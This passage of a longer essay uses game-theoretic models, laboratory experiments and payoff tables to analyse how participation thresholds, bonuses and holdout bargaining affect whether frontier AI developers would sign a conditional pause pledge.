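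The cheapest bonus is a good reputation. Campaigners could praise each company that signs and publicly blame each one that refuses, and recruits might prefer the signers, as Amodei says they prefer companies that adopt other safety practices. Unlike Tabarrok's bonus, this reward would go to signers whether or not the pledge took effect, but at a threshold of five it still makes signing strictly better than refusing. However, a company can also win praise for a promise it expects never to bind. Tech Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's June statement, and a reputational bonus would make such promises more attractive.

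*Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) studies crowdfunding in which backers can't tell good projects from bad. Entrepreneurs with strong projects are less likely to have to pay a bonus, so they are more likely to offer one, and backers can read the offer as a sign of quality. Similarly, a developer or government that offered a bonus for a pause pledge would give evidence that it expects the others to sign. The evidence would be weak if the payer could easily afford to lose the money.

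### A windfall clause among AI firms

One model already applies the theory to AI companies, though it deals with profits instead of pauses. A windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI firm to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether firms would want to sign one and whether it would make them more careful.

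The starting point is a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. Each firm has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. The model's enmity parameter measures how much a firm minds losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a firm considers a rival's win half as bad as a disaster.

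Suppose all the firms know one another's capabilities. The runner-up is willing to cut its safety well below the leader's to win, so the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. In equilibrium, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

A windfall clause helps because a firm minds losing less when the winner gives much of the prize away. Suppose firms promise half the prize and regard a donation as 40% as bad as disaster. Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. With the same lead of 0.2, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The winner's payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.51, even after the donation, and the loser's from 0.20 to about 0.35.

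The main case has two firms and an average disaster risk of about 23% without a clause. In it, firms gain even from promising to donate the whole prize, as long as they consider the donation at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. The range of acceptable clauses widens as the race gets more dangerous, whether because there are more firms, they are closer together, or losing matters more to them.

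The participation trigger addresses the problem that a firm can benefit from a safer race without signing. Bova and colleagues took the solution from Bagnoli and Lipman and from Tabarrok. The clause binds the winner only if all its competitors have also signed, so, as with the five developers, a firm should join whenever everyone joining is better than no one joining. The weakness is also the same. A firm that expects a rival to refuse has no positive reason to sign, because Bova and colleagues use the plain assurance contract without Tabarrok's bonus.

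They also found that most firms would not back out after learning who was ahead, because those firms would still prefer the clause to no clause. The exception is a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause, since the clause would only oblige it to donate.

A pause is harder to agree to than a windfall clause because every signatory gives something up from the first day. A windfall clause requires no payment until somebody has won, and a firm that thinks enormous profits are unlikely gives up very little by signing. Even with a windfall clause, Bova and colleagues worry that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep its money.

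### Changing the assumptions

In the example, the five developers are equal, know one another's payoffs, all value the pause, and keep their word. None of these assumptions is quite true of the real companies, and the example shows how much each one matters.

Suppose pausing costs the leading developer 6 instead of 3, because it has more to lose. If all five pause, it loses 1 (5 − 6), so it refuses and the unanimous pledge fails, even though the group as a whole would have gained 7. The other four would gain 8 in total, so they could pay the leader more than 1 to join and still come out ahead, but the developers would then have to negotiate the payment as well as sign the pledge. In Bova and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead refuses for a similar reason.

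Some companies' pauses would reduce the risk more than others'. This makes no difference to signing under a unanimous trigger, because either all five companies pause or none does, but it matters once the threshold drops below five. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* (Gradstein and Nitzan, 1990) analyses a case in which each additional participant adds less than the one before.

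Uncertainty about payoffs makes a unanimous pause much less likely. A developer gains from the joint pause only if it values each developer's pause at more than 0.6, because five times 0.6 equals the 3 it loses by pausing. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of valuing it that highly, the chance that all five do is about 59%.

A bonus can also attract developers that don't want a pause. A developer that values each pause at 0.5 would lose 0.5 from a joint pause and gain 0.5 from a failed pledge. It should sign whenever it thinks the pledge is more likely to fail than succeed, and if it is wrong, it ends up in a pause it never wanted. In the discussion of *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, another LessWrong post, a commenter worried that people who pledge only for the bonus might try to sabotage the contract.

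Asking the companies how much they value a pause may not help. Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 warning that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about a public good. Under a unanimous pledge with no side payments, a developer gains nothing by pretending not to care, because its refusal ends the pause. If side payments are on offer, a developer can profit by seeming reluctant.

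No trigger can help if a company doesn't want the pause. If Amodei counts the benefits forgone, one of his objections to pausing, as a loss of more than 5 to Anthropic, Anthropic is worse off even when all five stop. The payoff of 0 for a joint race also depends on what a company believes. A company that expects the race to end in disaster would put it far below 0 and accept much larger losses from pausing. Two executives who want the same things can therefore disagree about signing, and new evidence about the danger could change their answers when a new clause in the pledge would not.

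Leakage can also spoil the benefit. Schelling contrasted sailors who want a lighthouse with whalers who agree to limit their catch. The sailors need enough people to share the cost, and those who don't pay do them no harm. The whalers can't gain from restraint, however many of them join, if enough other boats keep hunting freely. A pause is more like whaling if the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced. Suppose a sixth developer outside the pledge speeds up and cancels half the benefit. Each of the five then gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so all of them would have done better not to pause.

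The models also assume that signatories comply. Tabarrok says explicitly that he is modelling an enforceable contract. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this assumption failing between governments, which come under great pressure in a pandemic to break earlier agreements on sharing supplies. Awrey's helmet is a smaller example. Once all five developers have signed, one that secretly keeps training gets 4 instead of the 2 it would get by complying, while the other four get 1 each. The gain of 2 from cheating is the same as the gain from continuing before the pledge. If inspectors catch secret training half the time, the penalty has to exceed 4 before a signatory does better by stopping.

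## How many rivals must join

In the five-developer example, each participant gives up 3 by pausing, however many others take part, but its benefit grows with the number of participants. The threshold therefore determines whether signing is worthwhile and how much of the gain goes to companies that don't sign.

### The smallest group for which pausing pays

The table gives the payoffs for every possible number of pausing developers, compared with a race in which all five continue.

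| Developers that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that continues | Joint gain of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | none left | 10 |

The smallest profitable group is the fewest developers that can pause together, while the others continue, and do no worse than if nobody had paused. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) calculate it by dividing the cost of one contribution by the benefit it brings to each player. For the developers, that gives three. This is one fewer than Schelling's k, which excludes a group that only breaks even.

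The joint gain rises by 2 with every extra participant, including the first, who loses by pausing. With three participants the joint gain is 6, but the two developers that keep training get all of it. A threshold of two would be even worse for signatories, since it would bind both of them to a pause that left each 1 worse off.

The minimum sensible threshold rises with the ratio of cost to benefit. If pausing cost 2 instead of 3, three developers could gain from pausing together. If it cost 4.5, all five would have to pause together to gain. Real companies would disagree about this ratio, and one that expects a pause to be costly has an honest reason to ask for a high threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that company from one that asks for a high threshold because it hopes the pledge will fail.

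### Groups that hold together without a trigger

A group can be profitable for its members and still break up. Economists call a group stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). They first used these conditions to study price-fixing cartels, according to a literature review in Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*.

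Suppose four of the five developers pause without any trigger, and one of them considers leaving. If the other three keep pausing, the leaver's payoff rises from 1 to 3, so it leaves. Each of the others then has the same reason to leave, and no group holds together. But if the other three go back to work because three participants only break even, the leaver's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so it does better to stay.

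A group of all five is unstable under either assumption. If one developer leaves, the other four still gain 1 each from pausing, so they have no reason to stop, and the leaver gets 4 instead of 2. So without a trigger, five identical developers can sustain a group of at most four, with the fifth free riding.

Economists studying environmental treaties reached similar but gloomier conclusions in the 1990s. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Scott Barrett (1994) modelled identical countries that each decide whether to join an agreement to cut pollution. Each country benefits from its own emissions and is harmed by everyone's. Members set their emissions jointly to maximise the group's welfare, while each outsider acts in its own interest. According to Grabisch and colleagues' summary of the results, only two or three countries typically join. Later work using one common set of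 cost and benefit functions found that at most four would join, however many countries there are. Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, add that in the early work the small group barely improved on having no agreement.

The groups in the treaty result are so small because pollution is a matter of degree. When one member leaves, the others relax their own cuts a little, which penalizes the leaver only mildly. A full halt to training is closer to all or nothing, so a departure can do more damage to the agreement, and this gives members a stronger reason to stay. The treaty result is therefore somewhat too pessimistic for a pause. A limit on computing power, or on how fast a model may improve, would be more like an emissions cut.

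The assumption that countries are identical is also a strong one. Singer and Musacchio dropped it in a simulation of twelve spacefaring nations deciding whether to bring down their dead satellites. The nations launched different numbers of satellites, and members of a group could pay one another to stay. Of the 4,096 possible groups, 1,280 were stable. The best of these achieved 46% of the clean-up that all twelve nations could have achieved together. Its members were the three nations with the most launches, which made about 64% of all launches, and the three with the fewest. Singer and Musacchio chose the list of nations somewhat arbitrarily, so the exact numbers mean little. But the simulation shows that a stable group can be much larger than three when its members differ and can pay each other.

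### What the threshold changes

In the treaty models, the size of the group depends heavily on what a country expects to happen if it leaves. Grabisch and colleagues describe two extreme assumptions. Under one, the remaining members carry on as before, so a country loses little by leaving and groups stay small. Under the other, any departure ends the whole agreement, and all countries can stay in, since none wants to end it. Some later models fall between these extremes and assume that a country considers who would follow it out.

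A minimum-participation trigger makes a pause pledge binding only while enough developers take part. If the threshold is five and exactly five have signed, one developer's withdrawal releases the other four. No signatory can leave and free ride on the others' pause, so the group of five is stable.

At any lower threshold, developers are again tempted to stay out, as players were in Tabarrok's contract with a refund bonus. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, prove a general result for identical, self-interested players. If the required number of members would gain from going ahead, then in any equilibrium without random choices, either exactly that number joins or the agreement fails. So if the minimum is four, no more than four join.

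It would therefore be a mistake to start the pause with a low threshold and count on the remaining companies to join later, because under these assumptions they have no reason to. They might still join for reasons outside the example, such as staff pressure or a change in the law.

For the threat of collapse to deter a company from refusing, the others must also convince it that they won't try again. If the fifth developer refuses and a five-company pledge fails, the other four could sign a new pledge the next day with a threshold of four and gain 1 each. A company that expects this will refuse the first pledge and wait for the second.

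### Who would choose a high threshold

The companies that set a pause pledge's minimum number of signatories may include some that never intend to sign. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this choice among countries as a three-stage game. Countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In the model, they settle on a binding minimum smaller than the full group, and a group of that size forms. The paper argues that this explains why all the countries at a negotiation often accept such a rule, even though it limits free riding and some of them don't intend to sign.

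In the five-developer example, a company that is sure it will stay out gets a payoff of 4 if the other four pause and 0 if the talks collapse. It would vote for a threshold of four, which keeps its rivals committed, and oppose a threshold of five, which could not be met without it. A company's support for a conditional pause is therefore weak evidence that it plans to take part. Negotiators could ask each company whether it would sign at the threshold it proposes.

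The vote changes if no developer knows yet whether it will be a member. McEvoy and colleagues assume that each player thinks it is as likely as any other to become one. At a threshold of four, a developer then has an 80% chance of getting 1 and a 20% chance of getting 4, an average of 1.6. At a threshold of five it gets 2 for certain, so all five developers would vote for unanimity.

The five developers would vote for a threshold of four instead of five if the fifth pause added too little. A pause costs 3 and benefits all five, so it raises their joint gain only if it is worth more than 0.6 to each of them. A pause by a developer two years behind the leaders might well be worth less than that, in which case the group does better if that developer keeps working.

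### The price of requiring everyone

Unlike a unanimous pledge, a pledge with a threshold of four can still take effect if one developer refuses. The table gives the chance that enough developers are willing to join, assuming each is equally likely to be willing, independently of the others.

| Chance that each developer is willing | All five willing | At least four willing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 98% |
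| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 80% | 33% | 74% |
| 70% | 17% | 53% |

The difference between requiring every company and requiring most of them grows with the number of companies counted. The marchers asked for every major lab in the world. If that means ten companies, each independently 90% likely to be willing, there is a 35% chance that all ten are willing and a 93% chance that at least eight are.

These figures are calculated as if the companies' decisions were independent, but they aren't. A frightening accident would make all the companies more willing to join, making unanimity much easier to reach than the table implies. One chief executive's public refusal could make the others less willing.

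The right-hand column also assumes that every willing developer signs, but at a threshold of four, a willing developer has a reason to stay out, since the pledge may succeed without it. Suppose all five choose at the same moment and cannot agree on who will stay out. In the only equilibrium where they all behave alike and might succeed, each signs with probability two-thirds. At that rate, the expected gain from signing when the pledge would otherwise fail equals the expected gain from staying out when it would succeed anyway. At least four developers then sign only 46% of the time. Making more of them willing doesn't help, because willing developers would gamble on staying out more often.

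If each developer is 90% likely to be willing, unanimity succeeds 59% of the time, and a threshold of four succeeds 46% of the time if the willing developers gamble in this way. At 80%, unanimity succeeds 33% of the time, and the threshold of four does better even with the gambling. The two rules do equally well at about 86%.

If the companies can instead agree on who stays out, the threshold of four does much better. Suppose exactly four sign whenever at least four are willing. Their joint gain is then 8, compared with 10 when all five sign under a unanimity rule. Unanimity therefore gives the higher average gain only if each developer is more than about 95% likely to be willing. Few people would be that confident about any of the five largest American developers.

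Open negotiation probably puts real companies between the two cases. They would see who had already signed, and the last few to decide would know whether the pledge depended on them. But this gives each company a reason to refuse early and publicly, so that the others know the pledge will fail unless they all sign. If two companies try this at once, the pledge fails even though every company wanted it.

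### Groups that chose their own threshold

McEvoy and colleagues tested how people choose a threshold and whether they then sign. They put 72 participants into fixed groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, a player started with 10 units and could give them all up to make one contribution, which paid every member of the group 4.5 units, including the contributor. The smallest group that could profit by contributing was three, since two contributions would return only 9 units to each player. In half the sessions, three players earned 5 units from each contribution and three earned 4, which made little difference.

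The players first voted on how many members an agreement needed, and they could see one another's intended votes for a minute before the votes became final. The most popular number became the threshold. They then had a minute to join or refuse while watching the others' decisions come in, so each could tell when the agreement depended on them. If enough people joined, every member had to contribute, and otherwise nobody contributed.

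In half of the sessions, every contribution was useful, so the group did best when all six members joined. In the other half, contributions after the third added no benefit, so the group did best when three members joined and the other three free-rode.

| Members required | Chosen, when all six contributions were useful | Agreement formed | Chosen, when only three were useful | Agreement formed |
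|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 2 | 17 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 59 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 86 | 82 | 31 | 22 |
| Total | 120 | 102 | 120 | 57 |

When everyone's contribution counted, groups usually required all six members to join, and the agreement then formed 95% of the time. In theory, a unanimous pledge can fail because everyone expects it to, but that hardly ever happened, probably because the players could watch the signatures come in. The groups earned 87.5% of the highest possible earnings, compared with the 37% they would have earned by doing nothing.

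Groups did much worse when three contributions were enough. Self-interested players should always have required three members and then formed the agreement, because each member would have ended with 13.5 instead of 10. Groups chose that threshold about half the time, and fewer than half of those agreements formed. Groups earned 68.7% of the maximum, not far above the 54% they would have earned by doing nothing.

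Most failures came from people who refused when the agreement depended on them. In 29 of the 31 cases where a three-member agreement failed, the person who blocked it had voted for a threshold of three or more. In 18 of those 29 cases, that person had voted for exactly three.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unequal outcomes. A member of a three-person agreement gets 3.5 more than with no agreement, but three of the other five players each end up 10 ahead of that member, an average gap of 6 across the five. Someone who counts each unit of that average gap as a loss of more than about 0.58 would prefer no agreement. Such a person might still vote for a threshold of three, hoping that others will join and they can stay out.

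Even companies that don't care about fairness have a commercial reason to refuse a pause that doesn't include everyone. A rival that keeps training while four others pause could take their customers and use the money to build a bigger lead. For that reason, the board of one of the four might refuse to sign even if the company would gain from the pause. If so, a threshold below the full group would fail more often than a simple payoff calculation would predict.

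In the example with four pausing developers, the three-unit gap between the outsider and the members already includes some lost business. Whether a company minds the gap beyond that loss depends on its managers. The enmity parameter in Bova and colleagues' windfall model describes this attitude.

### Experiments that set the threshold in advance

Players in McEvoy and colleagues' experiment picked their own thresholds, so the groups that chose six may have been the more cooperative ones. Gerber and colleagues avoided this problem by imposing the rule. Each player in a group of four decided whether to join an institution that required members to contribute all their money. If all four joined, each ended with 1.6 times their starting money. If three joined, the members ended with 1.2 times and the outsider with 2.2 times.

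Some groups needed all four members, while others needed only three. A final set first tried for all four and, if that failed, could try again with a requirement of three.

Groups that needed three members formed slightly fewer institutions than groups that needed four, even though a single refusal couldn't stop an agreement under the lower requirement. The difference could be due to chance. Earnings were highest where groups needed everyone to join, either as the only rule or at the first attempt.

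The groups with a second chance are the most relevant to a pause because they test whether people exploit a fallback. In theory, a player who expects the second round to succeed should refuse in the first, hoping to stay outside and earn 2.2 instead of 1.6. Under one way of narrowing down the equilibria, the institution always forms in the second round with three members. The earnings suggest that the fallback did much less harm than this. Companies could perhaps try for unanimity first and keep a lower threshold in reserve, although with lawyers and strategists they would probably notice the incentive to refuse more often than students do.

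Gerber and colleagues also found that many groups went ahead with three members and tolerated the free rider, which they read as evidence against a widespread dislike of inequality. Their results are closer to those of McEvoy and colleagues than this reading suggests. Nearly half of the three-person agreements in McEvoy and colleagues' groups formed, and in both experiments a player had to mind inequality about equally strongly (roughly 0.6 per unit of the gap) before refusing such an agreement.

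Two older experiments let people form groups with no minimum size. In Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), players first decided whether to join, and the members then voted on whether to contribute. Theory predicts that self-interested players will form the smallest profitable group, but according to Gerber and colleagues, when groups did form an institution, it usually included everyone. In Dannenberg and colleagues (2010), some groups asked less of their members to attract more, and this generally didn't raise overall earnings. If companies respond similarly, making a pause narrower or shorter won't by itself bring in the reluctant ones.

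McEvoy and colleagues report average earnings of 87.5% of the maximum and compare this with 60.5% in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment and 22% in Dannenberg and colleagues'. The difference is large, but it can't all be attributed to the participation rule because the experiments also differed in other ways.

Overall, the laboratory evidence favours requiring everyone to join when everyone's contribution matters. But the players in these experiments knew the rules and payoffs, and full participation made every one of them better off in money. Requiring unanimity is risky because some party may not want the agreement at all. The experiments mostly removed that risk, but a pause pledge among five companies would face it. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were very special, with identical players, small groups and perfect enforcement, though they expect the basic findings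 to carry over to more complex settings.

### A model of racing AI developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, illustrates how large these effects could be in AI. The paper models three equal developers during a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its computing power to devote to research on more capable models throughout the takeoff. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

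Each of the three developers adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of them all. The risk grows with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. If no catastrophe happens, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value at the end. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

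In the race, each of the three developers puts 50% of its computing power into research. The takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three. The share that maximises their joint payoff is 0.06% of computing power, which is nearly a complete pause. The takeoff then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

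To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much risk an extra month of delay must remove before a developer accepts it. He measures this in cumulative hazard, a running total of danger that he converts into a probability. Under the common rule, the month must remove 0.25 percentage points of hazard to make up for the later payoff. A racing developer needs it to remove 8.3 points, which includes the same 0.25, another 0.5 because the developer bears only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because it could lose the prize to a rival.

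### One restrained developer

Gan then holds one developer to a slower pace and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three kept the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

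The rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, when one developer drops almost all its research, partly because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. But the restrained developer gets only 27% of the benefit that the same limit would bring if it bound everybody. For small acts of restraint near the starting point, the rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it's smaller. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between slowing down and speeding up.

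This result quantifies the leakage argument and supports the companies' claim that a lone pause is costly and achieves little. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a lone pause achieves nothing. In the model, cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 75% to 57% would be worth a great deal to everyone outside the industry.

Gan doesn't report what happens if two of the three developers pause, which is the case that matters for setting a threshold, but the result follows from his formulas. The next table gives a developer's payoff as a multiple of what the developer would be worth at the end without the prize. In the row for two pausing developers, the third keeps its research at 50%.

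| Developers at the common rule's pace | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to each at that pace | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | none | 0.48 |
| One | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Two | 39% | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| Three | 6% | 1.59 | none |

With three developers, the pattern is the same as in the five-developer example. A developer that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its payoff. Two is the smallest group that profits from slowing down together, and its gain is slight. The third developer then gets 2.24 by racing and 1.59 by joining, so it would stay out of a pledge that needed only two signatures. If the pledge needed all three, each developer would do better by signing, as long as the others signed.

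The 39% figure is probably too high. With two rivals barely moving, the third developer would already have about a 96% chance of the prize and gain very little from more speed. It would do better to slow down and lower its own risk of catastrophe. So in Gan's model, two companies out of three could achieve much more than one, because they leave the last company with nobody to race. But if two of three closely matched American developers paused, the third would still have several Chinese developers to race.

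Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to keep the common pace would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This objection is about keeping the pledge, and a trigger only helps get the companies to sign it.

### What the numbers can't settle

Gan calls the calibration illustrative and takes its main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75%, and a 40% risk under government limits, which determines how quickly safety research reduces risk. Nobody has measured any of them. He also chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing developers would spend exactly 50% on research. The model therefore can't show how fast real companies are racing, or that the prize is what drives them.

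The results change a lot with the level of danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%, but companies gain much less from it. His payoff formula gives each developer about 1.2 times as much under the common rule as in the race, compared with about 3.3 times when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Two companies that face the same rivals but disagree about the danger could reasonably disagree about whether a unanimous pledge is worth signing. When the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, 50% research is not an equilibrium at any strength of competition for the prize.

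The value of the delay comes entirely from what safety researchers learn during it. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the world's exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's model even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. A pledge that stops training and idles the safety teams would lose much of its value.

Several other simplifications bear on the threshold. The three developers are identical, so the model can't show which company's signature matters most. Each keeps the same research share throughout, so none can pause for six months, watch the others and resume. The developers' payoffs exclude customers' payments, so the model understates what a pause would cost a company with investors to satisfy. Every company would also lose everything in the same catastrophe, so the model leaves out executives who expect the danger to fall mainly on other people.

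## The leverage of holdouts

Unlike a free rider, which stays out of a pause because the others will pause without it, a holdout withholds a signature that the others need in order to pause. It does this either to get something in return or to stop the pause altogether. *Holdouts and Free Riders* (Cohen 1991) compares the two problems informally, and *Free Riders, Holdouts, and Public Use* (Miceli 2009) models them as a pair of simple games.

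In Miceli's holdout game, a buyer wants two adjoining plots of land for one project. Suppose each plot is worth 100 alone, the pair is worth 240, and delaying both sales costs 10. If both owners sell now, each gets 120. If one sells now and the other waits, the first gets 100 and the second gets 140, because the buyer now needs the second plot to complete the pair. If both wait, they split 230 and get 115 each. Each owner gets more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and together lose 10.

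A participation trigger removes part of this problem. Unlike a landowner who sells first and permanently gives up the land, a developer that signs a five-company pledge first gives up nothing until the other four have signed. It can still end up having to make concessions to get the last company to sign.

### What the last signature is worth

Suppose the threshold is five and four developers have committed. The whole joint gain of 10 now depends on the last developer. If the other four bargain with it as a single group and the two sides split the gain equally, it ends up with 5. The pause itself gives it 2, so the others pay it 3, or 0.75 each, which leaves each of them with 1.25.

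| Outcome | Last developer | Each of the other four | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It signs without payment | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| It signs for a payment of 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 10 |
| It gets a full exemption and the others pause | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The equal split is only one possible result. If the last developer could make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it could ask for almost all of the 8 that the others gain. If the other four could make the final offer, they could pay nothing, and the last developer would still sign for its own gain of 2. Its advantage also comes from being last, since all five signatures are equally necessary. If the five settled all the terms together before anyone signed, none would have a special claim to payment.

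The four can't easily tell a bluff from a real objection. Suppose the last developer says that pausing would cost it 6 and that it therefore needs a payment of slightly more than 1. Paying leaves the four with almost 7 between them. Offering nothing gets them 8 if the developer is bluffing and 0 if it isn't. They should pay unless they are at least 87.5% sure that it is bluffing, and a developer that knows this has a strong incentive to exaggerate its costs.

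A holdout AI company would probably ask for something other than cash, such as an exemption for a training run it has already started. In the example, a full exemption is worse for both sides than a payment of 3, because it gives up the benefit of the fifth pause. But an exemption is easier to describe as a technical detail, and a chief executive may find it easier to defend than a payment to a competitor.

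The company could also ask for access to rivals' models or computing power. Signatories with idle training chips could lend some of them cheaply, and a holdout that used them to serve its customers would do little harm to the pause. If it used them for training, the signatories' chips would add to the leakage. Access to a better model is riskier still, because a company can use a rival's model to improve its own.

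A company that is behind might prefer a later pause so that it can catch up first. A capability ceiling such as Pachocki's common limits would allow this without negotiation, since a developer below the ceiling could keep training until it got there. Governments also bargain before joining a treaty late, as Russia did before it ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

### The waiting game

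When the threshold is four, no single developer has a veto. Suppose three have signed and two are undecided. Either can meet the threshold by signing, but if only one signs, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both sign, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

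If the two must decide at the same moment and can't agree on who will sign, then in the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each signs with probability one-third, so at least one signs 56% of the time.

The result is worse if they can sign whenever they like and the pause loses value while they wait. In the equivalent equilibrium, each expects to get 1, the same as it would get by signing immediately. Together they expect 2, but they would have shared 5 if either had signed on the first day. Waiting therefore wastes 60% of the pause's value on average. This share is the same however quickly the value declines, because a faster decline also makes them give in sooner.

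*Not it* (McEvoy, 2009) notes that, in theory, members of a group that doesn't need everyone should race to opt out first. A chief executive who announces early that his company will never sign is doing this, whether or not he means to.

Economists had long expected negotiation to solve such problems. The Coase theorem holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the outcome that is best for them jointly. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that nobody has to join the negotiation. In their model, each person first decides whether to take part, and those who do then bargain freely among themselves. The results ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even a very small transaction cost upset the efficient equilibrium.

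Even perfect negotiators might therefore end with four of the five developers pausing and the fifth free riding. A summit can produce a sensible agreement among the companies that attend and still reward the one that stayed away.

Being able to charge the absent party later doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to hold out. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a worse one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each family gains 8. If one refuses to contribute, the other buys the worse cable and sells it access for 10. The family that refused then gains 10 and the buyer gains 5, so each has a reason to let the other buy. Similarly, a developer that skipped the talks could ask for the signatories' safety tools afterwards,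 and the signatories would probably want it to have them.

*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's game. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the model predicted. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, presents a model in which two parties always reach an efficient outcome, even when taking part is voluntary, while larger groups sometimes can't. If that holds for AI, a pact between two leading developers would be easier to reach than one among five.

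### Offers that lapse if anyone refuses

*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) gives the general theory of a sponsor who makes offers to several parties when each party's acceptance affects the others. In one example, a buyer who would run a company better tries to take it over. The shares will rise after the takeover, so each shareholder would like to keep their own while the others sell, and the takeover can fail because too few sell. Creditors of a struggling firm have the same problem, because each gains when the others forgive some of the debt.

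Segal shows that when outsiders benefit from other people's agreements, a sponsor who makes separate offers typically signs up too few parties. The sponsor can do better with an offer that lapses if anyone rejects it. In the takeover, the buyer would purchase all the shares or none, so a shareholder who refused would get no rise in price. A pledge that needs all five developers works the same way.

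Such an offer works only if every party responds. If each party has a 2% chance of failing to respond for an unrelated reason, such as a lost letter, five parties will all respond 90% of the time, but a thousand shareholders almost never will. Segal proves that in large groups, such small frictions make each person's decision practically irrelevant to the outcome, and the inefficiency returns. There are few enough frontier developers to avoid this problem.

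All-or-nothing terms are harder to commit to in a pause. Segal's sponsor can bind itself to drop the offer, but four developers could sign a new pledge without the fifth, and a government that wants a pause would be tempted to settle for four. The all-or-nothing pledge works best if the four would lose by pausing without the fifth, as they might if the fifth were the strongest developer.

### Conditions that nobody expects to meet

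A company can also sign a conditional pledge because it is confident that somebody else will refuse. Suppose it would lose 4 units of value in a joint pause and thinks there is a 1% chance that the trigger will be met. Its expected loss from signing is 0.04 units, so signing is worthwhile if it earns praise from customers, recruits or legislators that is worth more than that, even though the company firmly opposes pausing.

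Such a pledge can do harm if it persuades legislators that the industry is already handling the problem. It is also risky for the company, because if all five developers sign, each expecting another to refuse, all five are bound. The company takes this risk only if the pledge names the members, the threshold and the work to be stopped. If the wording is vague, the company can argue that the condition hasn't been met even when it has.

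Critics say a company that wants a pause doesn't need to set a condition. When AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web quoted him in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* and also reported the suspicion that the big companies were using caution to keep smaller competitors out.

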